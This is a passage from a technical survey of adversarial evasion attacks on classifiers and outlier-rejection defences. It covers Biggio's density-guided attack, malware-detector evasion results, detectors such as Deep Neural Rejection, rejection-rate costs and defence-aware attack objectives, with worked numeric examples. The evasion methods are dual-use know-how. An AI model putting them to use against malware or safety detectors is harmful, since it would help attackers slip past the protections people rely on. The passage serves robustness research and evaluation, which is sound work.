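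The starting points in that test came from PGD with a budget of 0.15, fifteen times the budget under test. PGD might find no starting points on a saturated classifier, but a real sample from another class would also work. The attack can still stop at a point that is only locally the nearest, so running it from several starting points in different classes helps.

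## Steering the attack toward regions where real data lie

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues added a density term to the objective to keep the search out of flat regions far from the training data. The term rewards points that resemble known legitimate samples. They call it the mimicry component, after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as ordinary traffic. It gives the search a direction where the score provides none, but it also pulls the search off the steepest route, which weakens some attacks.

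### The objective

Within the usual budget, the attack minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ)

The sum covers n samples that the classifier labels legitimate. The kernel k measures how close x is to each of them. In their experiments, Biggio and colleagues used

k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

where d is the l1 distance. The kernel equals 1 at the sample itself and falls to about 0.37 at a distance of h, which is called the bandwidth. The average of the kernels is a kernel density estimate, which is high where many legitimate samples lie nearby. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much this counts relative to g, and a λ of zero gives the plain attack.

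Differentiating the term introduces a factor of 1/(nh), so a single sample can change the slope of F along any feature by at most λ/(nh). Biggio and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ so that λ/(nh) is at least comparable with the range of g. In their malware experiments, n was at most 50 and h was 10, so they set λ to 500.

Their printed algorithm and formulas need two corrections. The l1 gradient multiplies each kernel value by x − xᵢ, but it should use only the sign of each difference. The stopping rule's sign is also reversed, so the search would end after any step that lowered F.

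### A worked case

Suppose an input has one feature and

g(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(10 − 5x))

The function g(x) is the sigmoid of 5x − 10. The classifier labels x malicious when g(x) is 0.5 or more, so the boundary is at x = 2. The attack starts at x = 4, takes steps of 0.1, and stops when a step lowers the objective by less than 0.001. The only legitimate sample is at 0, and the objective uses h = 2 and λ = 1.

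| | x = 4 | x = 3.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.999955 | 0.999925 | −0.00003 |
| Density estimate | 0.1353 | 0.1423 | +0.0069 |
| F | 0.8646 | 0.8577 | −0.0070 |

The plain attack stops after this one step, with the input still classified as malicious, while the attack with the density term continues. From x = 3.2 onward, g alone falls by more than 0.001 per step, and the attack crosses the boundary on its twenty-first step.

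The same case shows why λ has to grow with n and h. With nine more legitimate samples at −100, the average is ten times smaller near the start. The first step lowers F by only 0.0007, so the search stops unless λ is at least about 1.4. Restoring the term's original strength takes a λ of 10. With the single sample and an h of 200, the kernel is so wide that the first step raises the density estimate by only 0.0005, so λ again has to be larger. A very small h also requires a large λ, because the density estimate is flat at the starting point. At h = 0.2, λ would have to exceed 700,000 to keep the search going.

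The plain attack was moving in the right direction when it stopped. With steps of fixed length, it would also have crossed the boundary at the twenty-first step without the stopping rule. If the attack had instead minimized the score before the sigmoid, 5x − 10, that score would have dropped by 0.5 at every step.

The density term matters more when following the score alone leads away from legitimate data. In the earlier Gaussian-kernel example, the search started at −0.5 and moved left into a flat malicious region, away from the legitimate sample at 4. With h = 2, a λ of 15 is just enough to turn the search to the right, over the peak and across the boundary.

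### Digits and malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the term on the handwritten 3 that they altered so that a classifier would label it a 7. The classifier was a linear support vector machine trained on 100 digits, and each of the attack's 500 steps changed the image by a total of ten grey levels.

With λ at 0, g fell quickly, and the final image fooled the classifier but barely resembled a 7. Raising λ to 10 slowed the fall in g and made the image look like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that the term was not the best choice here, since the attack already succeeded easily without it.

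They then tested the attack with this term on their PDF malware detectors. They split 500 malicious and 500 benign files at random into equal training and test sets, repeated this five times and averaged the results. The detectors used about 100 feature counts per file. The attack could raise these counts by up to 50 in total but could not lower them. As in the tests without the term, the false-alarm rate was 0.5% and the surrogates were trained on 100 files.

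Biggio, Corona and colleagues discuss the support vector machine results further in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). The table combines both papers' findings on what changed when λ went from 0 to 500.

| Detector | Full knowledge | Limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | fewer evasions | fewer evasions |
| Support vector machine with Gaussian kernel | significantly more | no significant improvement |
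| Neural network | many more | many more |

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack cannot get stuck in a flat region, and the density term only diverts it from the direction that lowers g fastest. On the Gaussian-kernel classifier, the attack without the density term sometimes stopped at a point still classified as malicious. Adding the term moved the search toward legitimate files, where g was lower.

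The neural networks' scores were so flat that the attack without the density term could not start on many malicious files. The networks therefore appeared much more robust than the support vector machines, and someone choosing a detector from that test alone would have picked the networks because the attack on them had failed.

Biggio and colleagues also expected the term to help attackers who rely on a surrogate, because a surrogate's scores are least reliable far from its training data. The experiments offer little support for this. The term brought no significant gain against the Gaussian-kernel detector under limited knowledge, and flat scores alone can explain the gain against the neural networks. The rule against lowering counts may have hidden some of the benefit, since it made legitimate files harder to imitate.

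### When the term does not pay

The density term usually means the attack must change the input more to reach the same score. Suppose the classifier is linear and the term turns the search 60 degrees away from the steepest direction. Each unit of l2 distance then lowers g by half as much, so the attack must move twice as far to reach the boundary.

The density term can also make the search miss a nearby point that evades the classifier. Some classifiers have blind spots, where they assign a known class to regions far from all training data. An attack without the density term can easily reach a blind spot labelled legitimate, but the term steers the search away because the region contains no legitimate samples. Biggio and colleagues warned in 2014 that this matters most when the budget is strict.

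For example, let g(x) = 4 − x², so that only inputs from −2 to 2 inclusive are malicious. There is one legitimate sample, at 6. The attack starts at −0.1 with a budget of 2, and the density term has h = 2 and λ = 10.

| Attack | Direction | Final x | g | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | left | −2.1 | −0.41 | legitimate |
| With density term | right | 1.9 | 0.39 | malicious |

Raising the budget to 2.2 would let both attacks succeed. This classifier mislabels the point on the left, and a robustness test should count that error. The point is less dependable for an attacker working from a surrogate, because the data don't require the real classifier to make the same error. A classifier that rejects inputs far from its training data would also reject this point if it were far enough away.

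Neither version finds every mistake, so a tester can run the attack with λ at 0 and at a few positive values, and count an input as vulnerable if any run succeeds. Each run should keep the point with the lowest g, because a point with a lower F may have a higher g and still be classified correctly.

### From small sigmoid networks to modern ones

The 2013 networks had one hidden layer and applied a sigmoid to every hidden unit and to the output. Biggio and colleagues differentiated this output, g, so their gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is about 0.00005 at the start of the worked case. The factor disappears when the attack uses the score before the final sigmoid, as attacks on logits do.

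The hidden sigmoid units can flatten the score in the same way. Modern networks often use rectified linear units (ReLUs) instead, which pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero, so an active unit does not shrink the gradient. A logit-based attack on such a network avoids both causes of flatness, so the density term probably matters much less there than the 2013 results suggest.

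Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, tested the density attack on Android malware detectors built from networks with two hidden layers of 160 ReLUs. They attacked 800 malicious apps from each of two collections, Drebin and Androzoo. For four of their six detectors, the table shows the share of malicious apps still detected under the density attack and under the strongest of four PGD variants. A lower share means a stronger attack.

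| Detector | Drebin, density | Drebin, PGD | Androzoo, density | Androzoo, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.13% | 22.63% |
| Trained against one PGD variant | 78.13% | 49.00% | 2.63% | 26.00% |
| Trained against all four | 70.13% | 72.38% | 30.63% | 52.38% |
| Ensemble trained against all four | 76.13% | 81.75% | 54.50% | 88.38% |

The density attack was stronger against all six detectors on Androzoo. On Drebin, it was stronger against three, weaker against two and tied against the undefended network. Part of its advantage in the last two rows may arise because those detectors had trained against the PGD variants but not against the density attack.

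On the undefended Androzoo network, two of the PGD variants and two other gradient attacks each left exactly 22.63% of the apps detected. A gradient-free attack guided by a single benign app left only 0.13% detected, so adversarial examples existed for nearly all the apps and the gradient attacks had stalled. Novelty cannot explain this result. The identical figures suggest that all four attacks failed on the same apps, perhaps because the gradient had vanished. The PGD variants maximise the classifier's own loss, so switching to the logit margin might have solved the problem without a density term.

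These rates also overstate what an attacker could achieve with working software. In a small check, Li and Li tested apps altered by a combined attack that included the density term. Of eight apps whose originals ran in an emulator, only three still worked after the changes.

The 2020 survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* credits the density term for successful evasion of several kinds of malware detector. That explanation is too broad, because the attack without the term did better on the linear detectors in 2013. Showing that the term caused a success requires running the same attack without it.

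### Penalties for moving away from the original class

An added term can also keep altered malware close to ordinary malware. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, studied this against drift monitors, which raise an alarm when the pattern of a classifier's outputs changes. Their objective adds a penalty to the cross-entropy for the benign class, and they tried three penalties:

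- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the relative sizes of the features before and after the change
- the l2 distance between the original and altered features
- maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a kernel to compare a whole batch of altered samples with the originals

Acharya and Zhang attacked a network with two hidden layers and more than 95% accuracy. The data came from 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows files, each described by 2,381 features. They changed these features directly and did not build altered files.

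They first allowed each standardised feature to change by only 0.0005. The success rate stayed between 3.08% and 3.71% in every configuration. They measured drift as the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the classifier's outputs on original and altered malware. The gap was 0.0183 without a penalty, 0.0159 with KL and 0.0121 with l2. With MMD it rose to as much as 0.0865, but only when the search started at the original sample. From a random start, MMD left the gap unchanged or slightly smaller.

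A success rate near 3% is weak evidence of evasion because it counts all malware labelled benign after the attack, including any the classifier had already missed. Acharya and Zhang do not report the miss rate on unmodified malware, so it is unknown how much of the 3% is due to the attack. The unpenalised attack again scored 3.10% with a budget ten times larger, which suggests that the classifier missed most of these samples from the start. Low drift at this budget may mean only that the attack hardly changed the classifier's outputs.

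Larger budgets are more informative. The drift figure here is the average population stability index, which compares the shares of outputs in different score ranges and is zero when those shares have not changed.

| Penalty | Success, budget 0.05 | Drift | Success, budget 0.1 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.37% | 0.328 | 72.04% | 0.511 |
| KL | 17.69% | 0.245 | 52.73% | 0.378 |
| MMD | 17.43% | 0.223 | 58.48% | 0.299 |
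| l2 | 2.85% | 0.067 | 3.09% | 0.076 |

The l2 penalty kept drift low by preventing almost all evasion. MMD looks much better here than at the tiny budget, reaching 58% success with less drift than the unpenalised attack produced at 22% success. This weakens the paper's conclusion that MMD makes attacks more detectable, although the evidence comes from a single network. Still, every attack in the table with a substantial success rate caused far more drift than the l2 attacks that mostly failed.

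### Generative models in place of the kernel

A kernel density estimate is a crude description of photographs, because two pictures of the same object can differ at almost every pixel. Recent attacks use generative models, which learn to produce realistic samples from a large collection of data. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, describes a 2024 attack by Zhang and colleagues that draws samples from a product of two distributions:

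p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x)

The first, p_vic, is an exponential of the classifier's loss and favours images with the target label. The second, p_dis, comes from a generative model and favours images with the same meaning as the original. If p_vic is exp(−cL(x)), where L is the targeted loss, the most probable image is the one that minimises

c · L(x) − log p_dis(x)

This objective has the same structure as the 2013 one but uses the logarithm of the density. In the worked case, the logarithm keeps the term from going flat far from the sample, because log k is −|x|/h, whose slope has the same size at every distance. With several samples, n also cancels out of the gradient, so λ no longer has to grow with n. However, p_dis describes variations of the original image, while Biggio and colleagues' density describes the class that the attack is trying to enter.

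*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same product to train classifiers. It proves that an untargeted p_vic is a valid probability distribution over images if the classifier function in the exponent is continuous. Pixel values have fixed limits, so the exponential is bounded and its integral is finite.

The distributions p_vic and p_dis may barely overlap. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* argues that this happens with robust classifiers, whose p_vic concentrates on images that look like the target class. An original image from another class does not look like that, so the samples come from the unlikely edges of both distributions and tend to be poor images. To fix this, the paper widens p_dis from variations of one picture to many pictures of the same subject, so that the two distributions can overlap more.

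The quality of the generative model also limits these attacks. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) tested attacks on six tabular datasets and three kinds of classifier. Its attack uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each row into a short code and reconstructs the row from it. The attack changes this code instead of the row, which tends to keep the result close to real data. Its performance varied between datasets, depending on how well the autoencoder had learned each one.

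For two attacks that changed the rows directly, the share of results that were statistical outliers ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the dataset, even with the same budget of 0.5. A fixed budget therefore does not ensure that altered rows still look like real data. The paper combines success and plausibility by multiplying the success rate by one minus the outlier rate. An attack with 80% success and 50% outliers would score 40%, but this equals the share of plausible successes only if the outlier rate among successful examples is also 50%.

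Images made with generative models can also differ greatly from the original. In a comparison on twelve pictures, *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) found that one earlier attack replaced large parts of the content and two others added visible artefacts. A tester using such an attack should check separately that each image still belongs to its original class, because if it doesn't, the classifier's new label may be correct.

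## How outlier rejection catches adversarial points

Outlier rejection means refusing to classify an input that lies too far from the training data. Many evasion attacks move an input across the decision boundary but leave it in a region with no real data, where outlier rejection can still catch it.

### Blind spots and indistinguishable points

An attack may push an input into a blind spot, far from all training data. It may instead move the input's feature vector in among the training samples of another class, producing an indistinguishable adversarial example. Melis and colleagues distinguished these two problems in 2017 because each needs a different fix.

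Blind spots exist because a learning algorithm can assign an empty region to any class without raising the training loss much. Biggio and Roli trace these blind spots to the common assumption that future inputs will come from the same source as the training data. If that were true, few inputs would fall in an empty region, but an attacker can put them there.

Melis and colleagues treat a blind spot as a weakness of the classifier, since a new classifier trained on the same features can learn to reject the empty region. They treat an indistinguishable example as a weakness of the features. If an altered picture of a detergent bottle has the same feature vector as a picture of a real cup, any classifier that receives only those features must accept both or reject both, so rejecting only the bottle requires different features.

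The same altered picture can therefore be indistinguishable to one classifier and an obvious outlier to another that uses other features.

### A score that falls with distance

Rejection requires a score that falls as the input moves away from the training data. For each class, Melis and colleagues use a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel to separate that class from all the others. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score, or rejects the input if no score is above zero.

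Suppose each class has a single centre, and its score at distance d from the centre is

2 exp(−d²) − 1

The classifier accepts a point 0.5 from the centre, which scores 0.56, but rejects a point 1.5 away, which scores −0.79. The cut-off is at a distance d of about 0.83, where exp(−d²) is one half.

In the table, class A is at 0 and class B is at 4 on a single feature. The last column shows a linear classifier that scores A as 2 − x and B as x − 2.

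| x | Score for A | Score for B | With rejection | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | −1.00 | A | A, score 1.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.79 | −1.00 | rejected | A, score 0.5 |
| 2.5 | −1.00 | −0.79 | rejected | B, score 0.5 |
| 3.5 | −1.00 | 0.56 | B | B, score 1.5 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −1.00 | rejected | B, score 8 |

Without rejection, an attack that starts at x = 0.5 would change the label at x = 2, after moving 1.5 units. With rejection, it has to move 2.67 units, to about 3.17, since points between the two accepted zones are now useless to the attacker. An attacker with a large enough budget can still succeed, because a point at 3.5 looks exactly like a member of class B.

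Far from both centres, the score is close to the constant −1, so the classifier rejects the input. If the constant were positive, as in the earlier example of a flat region, the classifier would accept every distant input.

A linear score grows with distance from the decision boundary. At x = 10, class B scores 8, four times its score at the class's centre. A threshold on that score would therefore reject inputs near the boundary but accept extreme outliers.

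Many modern networks behave like the linear classifier far from their data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for ReLU networks. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. If an input keeps growing in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the gaps between the logits grow steadily, so for almost every direction the highest probability approaches 1. The proof requires a condition that almost any normally trained network should meet.

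For instance, if two logits grow as 2t and t, the winning class has a probability of 0.73 at t = 1 and 0.99995 at t = 10. Rejecting low-confidence inputs cannot catch such points, even if the logits are first divided by a constant.

Hein and colleagues also proved that, by contrast, networks whose logits are weighted sums of Gaussian kernels give every class nearly the same probability far from the data. For example, suppose there are ten classes, the kernel is exp(−r²), where r is the distance to a training sample, and the weights of any two classes differ by at most 10 in total. Then every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 once the input is more than about 2.2 from all the training samples.

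The theorem about ReLU networks assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, so it does not directly apply to images.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) provides some direct evidence on images, though. It tests a shallow network of radial basis function (RBF) units, which, like Gaussian kernels, respond only near a stored point. A single gradient step with an l∞ budget of 0.25 made the network misclassify 55.4% of MNIST digits. Its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits, so a simple confidence threshold would have caught most of them. The attack was not designed to produce confident mistakes, which would be a harder test.

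Such units generalise poorly because they miss inputs that differ somewhat from the stored points. The same paper found deep versions hard to train, and every model that resisted attacks also made many errors on its training data. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) later reported more success with a different formulation and a rejection threshold.

Another approach keeps an ordinary network but changes how it behaves far from the data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise images and on the highest-confidence images they could find near each one. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the data.

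### Rejection in the iCub robot

Melis and colleagues tested their rejection rule on the vision system of the iCub robot. A deep network trained on ImageNet turns each picture into 4,096 features, which a separate classifier uses to label the picture. To learn a new object, the robot retrains only this classifier, because retraining the whole network would take too much computing power. A defence that changes only the classifier therefore suits the robot, which can ask its human teacher to name any object it rejects.

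The main dataset has 28 classes, with four examples of each of seven types of household object. The robot has trouble telling one cup from another, so the researchers also used a smaller dataset with one example of each type. They took 100 pictures per class, or 2,800 for the first dataset and 700 for the second.

The experiments compared a linear support vector machine, one with a Gaussian kernel, and the same Gaussian-kernel machine with rejection. The attacks were both targeted and untargeted, with increasing l2 budgets. Accuracy fell at about the same rate for the two classifiers without rejection. With rejection, it fell more slowly in most of the tests, and the attacker needed a much larger budget to reduce it by the same amount.

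The accuracy of the classifier with rejection rose at first as the attack's budget grew. Melis and colleagues suggest that slightly altered images immediately land in blind spots, where the classifier rejects them. With a larger budget, the attack can move them into the target class, where rejection no longer works. Biggio and Roli, reviewing the same experiment, describe the defence as effective only against small changes.

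A separate measurement helps explain how quickly this happens. The researchers changed each training image by an l2 distance of exactly 10, once in a random direction and once in an adversarial direction, and measured how far its features moved.

| Change to the picture | Average shift in the features | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Adversarial | 2.386 | 0.386 |

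The adversarial change moved the features more than a hundred times as far. An input distance of 10 is tiny for these pictures, far below the 150 to 200 that Biggio and Roli give for barely visible changes.

This limits any rejection rule that uses only the last layer. The rule makes the attacker move the features further, but at the measured rate, each extra unit of feature distance requires only about four units of input distance. The true figure probably rises as the attack goes on, since rejection did make attacks on the robot noticeably harder.

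Melis and colleagues conclude that changing the classifier on top of the deep network can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. They suggest training the network so that small changes to an image cause only small changes in its features.

### Looking at several layers

Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, kept the network unchanged and gave the rejection rule additional features from earlier layers. Even a slightly altered image can look typical of the wrong class at the last layer but unusual at an earlier one.

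The defence trains a Gaussian-kernel support vector machine on the features from each of three layers. With ten classes, the three machines produce thirty scores, which a combiner, another Gaussian-kernel machine, turns into ten final scores. The classifier rejects the input if the highest final score is no greater than a threshold θ, so rejection acts as an eleventh class whose score is always θ.

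The combiner's scores also fall with distance from its training data, so it should give low scores to combinations unlike any in that data, such as strong support for a 7 from the last layer and for a 3 from the layer before it.

A support vector machine's scores on its own training samples are unrealistically good, so Sotgiu and colleagues trained the combiner on scores for held-out samples. They split the data into three parts, trained each layer's support vector machine on two parts, used it to score the third, and repeated this for each part.

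The underlying networks were trained on 30,000 MNIST digits or 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the support vector machines were then trained on 10,000 other samples. Each test used 1,000 further samples, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. They compared the defence with the undefended network and the earlier method of Melis and colleagues, which uses only the last layer. For both defences, they set the threshold to reject 10% of clean inputs.

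The evaluation used maximum-confidence attacks that took the rejection rule into account. The undefended network did slightly better on clean inputs, since it never rejects anything. Under attack, both defences outperformed the undefended network on both datasets, and the defence with three layers did slightly better than the one with only the last layer. At small attack budgets, both defences rejected more inputs as the budget grew. At larger budgets, both failed to detect adversarial examples that had come to resemble training samples.

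On CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0.1 to 1, and on MNIST with a budget of 0.5, the three-layer defence was more accurate overall than the last-layer method, even though it rejected fewer inputs. It correctly labelled more of the inputs it accepted, which Sotgiu and colleagues attribute to tighter boundaries around each class.

These are the developers' own results from 2019, and a later re-evaluation revised them downward. The gain from two extra layers was modest even in the original results.

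### How to count a rejection

Sotgiu and colleagues count rejecting a clean input as an error, because the classifier should have labelled it. If the input has been attacked, they count either rejecting it or giving it its original label as a success.

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, first clean and then attacked.

| Inputs | Original label correct | Wrong label | Rejected | Accuracy |
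|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 880 | 20 | 100 | 88% |
| Attacked | 250 | 300 | 450 | 70% |

The classifier accepted and correctly labelled 25% of the attacked inputs, which is its 70% accuracy under attack minus its 45% rejection rate.

The change of rule also creates a jump in the curve at a budget of zero. If the attack is too weak to change any decision, the same classifier scores 98% instead of 88%, because the 100 rejected inputs now count as successes. This may partly explain the initial rise in accuracy for the iCub robot. A tester can check by plotting the rejection rate alongside accuracy. If the rate rises from its value on clean inputs, the classifier really is catching more points, as happened with both defences that Sotgiu and colleagues tested.

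A classifier that rejected every input would score 100% under attack and 0% on clean inputs, so accuracy under attack means little without the rejection rate on clean inputs.

Other studies count differently. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses end-to-end accuracy, which counts clean inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly, plus attacked inputs that it blocks. An attacked input that passes with its correct label does not count. In the example, 880 clean and 450 attacked inputs would count, or 1,330 out of 2,000 (66.5%). It therefore helps to check what each paper counts before comparing their figures.

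### Density in feature space

A classifier's own scores aren't the only way to recognise outliers. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimated how densely the training samples fill the region around an input. If the classifier predicts class t, the detector computes

K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

The sum covers the training samples xᵢ of class t, and φ gives the features in the last hidden layer. The detector flags the input if K(x) is too low. Biggio and colleagues added the same kind of estimate to their 2013 attack, but there the attacker tried to raise it.

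The detector flags ordinary inputs that fall between training samples if the bandwidth σ is too small, and misses outliers if σ is too large.

Feinman and colleagues expected density to catch points far from the class they imitate, but to struggle with points close to it. To catch close points that are also near the decision boundary, they added a measure of uncertainty. They ran the network 50 times with random units switched off and measured how much its output varied. They expected points close to the imitated class but far from the boundary to be the hardest to catch, because neither signal is strong there.

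They tested both signals on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 results below compare an attack that stopped at the boundary with one that continued well beyond it. The last column shows AUC, the chance that a detector combining both signals scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random image from the comparison set. Guessing would give 50%.

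| Attack | Uncertainty rose | Density fell | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the boundary | 83.4% | 76.4% | 81.05% |
| Continued well beyond it | 4.0% | 98.8% | 95.41% |

Past the boundary, the network became more certain of its mistake in almost every case, yet the density was lower than for the original picture, much as in blind spots. On MNIST, going further past the boundary helped the attacker instead, and AUC fell from 97.23% to 82.06%. So how far a point lies past the boundary isn't enough to determine whether a detector will catch it.

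Over all the attacks, AUC was 92.59% on MNIST, 85.54% on CIFAR-10 and 90.20% on SVHN. The comparison set included randomly disturbed pictures as well as clean ones, so a detector that reacted to any noise would fail the test. However, the combined detector had been trained on examples of the same four attack methods used in the test, and none of those attacks tried to avoid it. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), which introduced the noise-based detector described earlier, Hu and colleagues judged most detection techniques easy for an informed attacker to bypass.

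### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors often reuse the idea behind Deep Neural Rejection that a point can look normal at the last layer but unusual at other layers. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) tracks an input's features through the layers and reports over 80% detection accuracy on CIFAR-10. A detected example is expected to lie close to the wrong class in the last few layers, so the method uses earlier layers to recover the true label. It classified 44.17% of attacked images correctly, which suggests that the earlier layers often keep some information about the original class.

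Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how the difference between a clean picture and its altered version grows from one layer to the next. On average over 12 combinations of dataset and network, attacks caused unusually large growth at one or more layers in 87.5% of pairs, compared with 3.6% for harmless changes. Under attack, the largest jump accounted for about 70% of the total growth.

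A working detector never receives the clean version of a picture, so those percentages are not detection rates. Yun and colleagues therefore trained small networks, using only clean pictures, to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last one. If a new input's features don't relate across layers in the usual way, the reconstruction is inaccurate, often at just a few layers. A second test slightly transforms the picture and checks whether the output changes more than would be expected from the internal features.

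*FeatureLens* (2025) uses 51 measurements of the picture itself, such as its frequencies, edges and texture, instead of the network's features. It trains a simple classifier on these measurements to recognise attacked pictures. Melis and colleagues said indistinguishable examples require a different feature representation, and this is one way to provide it. An attacked picture whose features in the deep network match a cup's may still have traces of the attack in its pixels.

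*Provable Adversarial Detection* reports 97.0% to 97.9% accuracy at telling clean inputs from attacked ones under three standard attacks. Four other detectors scored between 51.1% and 91.3% on the same attacks.

The figures are far lower in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), which attacked its own detector directly. The paper adds a second network, the verifier, to check an unchanged classifier. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images designed to fool both. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives too little probability to the class the classifier chose. For example, if the classifier labels an image "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, the anomaly score is 0.9.

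Each test used 1,000 targeted adversarial examples that fooled the classifier, generated by attacks also designed to satisfy the verifier. The table shows AUC and the share of these examples that the system flags when it is allowed to reject 5% of clean inputs. STL-10 is a set of larger object photographs.

| Dataset | AUC, l∞ budget 8/255 | Flagged | AUC, l2 budget 3.0 | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
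| CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 38.8% | 64.5% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | 80.8% | 41.7% | 71.5% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 79.9% | 46.9% | 87.9% | 62.0% |

The l∞ figures are for PGD, an attack included in the verifier's training. Two other l∞ attacks gave almost the same results. The verifier also did substantially better than detectors based on confidence or features when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked those detectors directly.

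Under the l2 attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the verifier flagged adversarial pictures less often than clean ones at this threshold, yet its AUC was still well above 50%. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would reject most clean inputs, so a verifier can have a good AUC and still fail completely at the threshold a real system would use. The same caution applies to the AUC figures from 2017.

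Image size may explain why STL-10 did better. An l∞ change of 8/255 to a 32 × 32 colour image has an l2 length of at most 1.74, so an l2 budget of 3.0 allows much larger changes than the verifier was trained on. For a 96 × 96 image, the usual size in STL-10, the limit is 5.2. This explanation is untested, and the type of attack changed along with the distance.

### The cost in rejected clean inputs

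Every rejection rule rejects some legitimate inputs, and the threshold determines how many. In the worked example with centres at 0 and 4, suppose clean inputs vary around their own centre with a standard deviation of 0.4. The attack again starts at 0.5.

| Threshold | Accepted distance from a centre | Clean inputs rejected | Distance the attack must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.18 | 0.3% | 2.32 |
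| 0 | 0.83 | 4% | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 18% | 2.96 |

Each increase in the threshold makes the attacker move a little further, but the number of rejected clean inputs grows much faster. The last increase raises that number nearly fivefold and adds only 11% to the attacker's distance.

Melis and colleagues tried a stricter threshold on the seven-class robot data, letting each class's machine miss 5% more of its own validation samples. This made the system significantly more secure but less accurate on unaltered images. Sotgiu and colleagues found the same trade-off on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their 10% rejection rate is reasonable for comparing defences but would be high for a spam filter that has to deliver legitimate mail.

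Developers can set the threshold using only clean data, without knowing what attacks will come. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a defense for models that process both images and text. The defense counts how many attack-related internal features each picture activates, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of held-out clean pictures, such as 2%, exceeds it.

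For n clean scores and a target rejection rate α, Yun and colleagues set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 999 scores and a 5% target, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each predicted class, also with a 5% target, and measured average rejection rates of 5.1% to 5.6% on clean test images.

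These thresholds maintain the intended rate of rejecting clean inputs only while new clean inputs resemble those used to set the thresholds. Inputs from a different camera or a new version of a product can also look like outliers, and the system will then reject more legitimate inputs even if nobody is attacking it.

Testers should measure how often a detector rejects clean inputs, using data that wasn't used to build it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large input changes that leave the classifier's label the same. It found that feature-distance detectors failed once the attacker took them into account, and that one detector only seemed robust because it flagged 77% of clean inputs.

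The acceptable rate of rejecting clean inputs also depends on how common attacks are. If 10 of every 10,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector that catches 40% of them and rejects 5% of clean inputs will flag 4 attacks and about 500 legitimate inputs. A robot can ask a nearby teacher about each flagged input, but an unattended system must either discard them or have someone review them.

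## Choosing an objective for a classifier that rejects outliers

When a classifier can reject inputs, an evasion attack succeeds only if the classifier accepts the altered input and gives it a wrong label. A standard attack optimises only for the wrong label, so it often ends at an input that the classifier rejects. Evaluations usually count a rejection as a success for the defence, so the measured robust accuracy can be far too high.

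### Where a standard attack ends up

In the earlier example, class A is centred at 0 and class B at 4. Each class scores 2 exp(−d²) − 1 at distance d from its centre, and the classifier rejects an input if neither score is above zero. A minimum-distance attack that starts at 0.5 and does not account for the rejection rule stops just past x = 2, where B's score first exceeds A's. Both scores there are about −0.96, so the classifier rejects the point.

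Treating rejection as one more wrong class makes this worse. Its score is always 0, well above B's score of −1 at the start, so the margin compares A with rejection and B has no effect. The margin turns negative at x = 0.83, where the classifier starts rejecting inputs but has not mislabelled anything. Sotgiu and colleagues therefore expected attacks designed without knowledge of their defence to rarely evade it.

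### The objective published with Deep Neural Rejection

To test Deep Neural Rejection, Sotgiu and colleagues used a defence-aware attack that minimises

Ω(x′) = s_y(x′) − max s_j(x′)

within the perturbation budget. Here s_y is the true class's final score, and the maximum covers every other class except rejection. This is the logit margin applied to the scores of the whole defended system, so the gradient reflects the support vector machines as well as the network underneath.

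| x | Ω | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | A |
| 2 | 0 | rejected |
| 2.5 | −0.21 | rejected |
| 3.5 | −1.56 | B |

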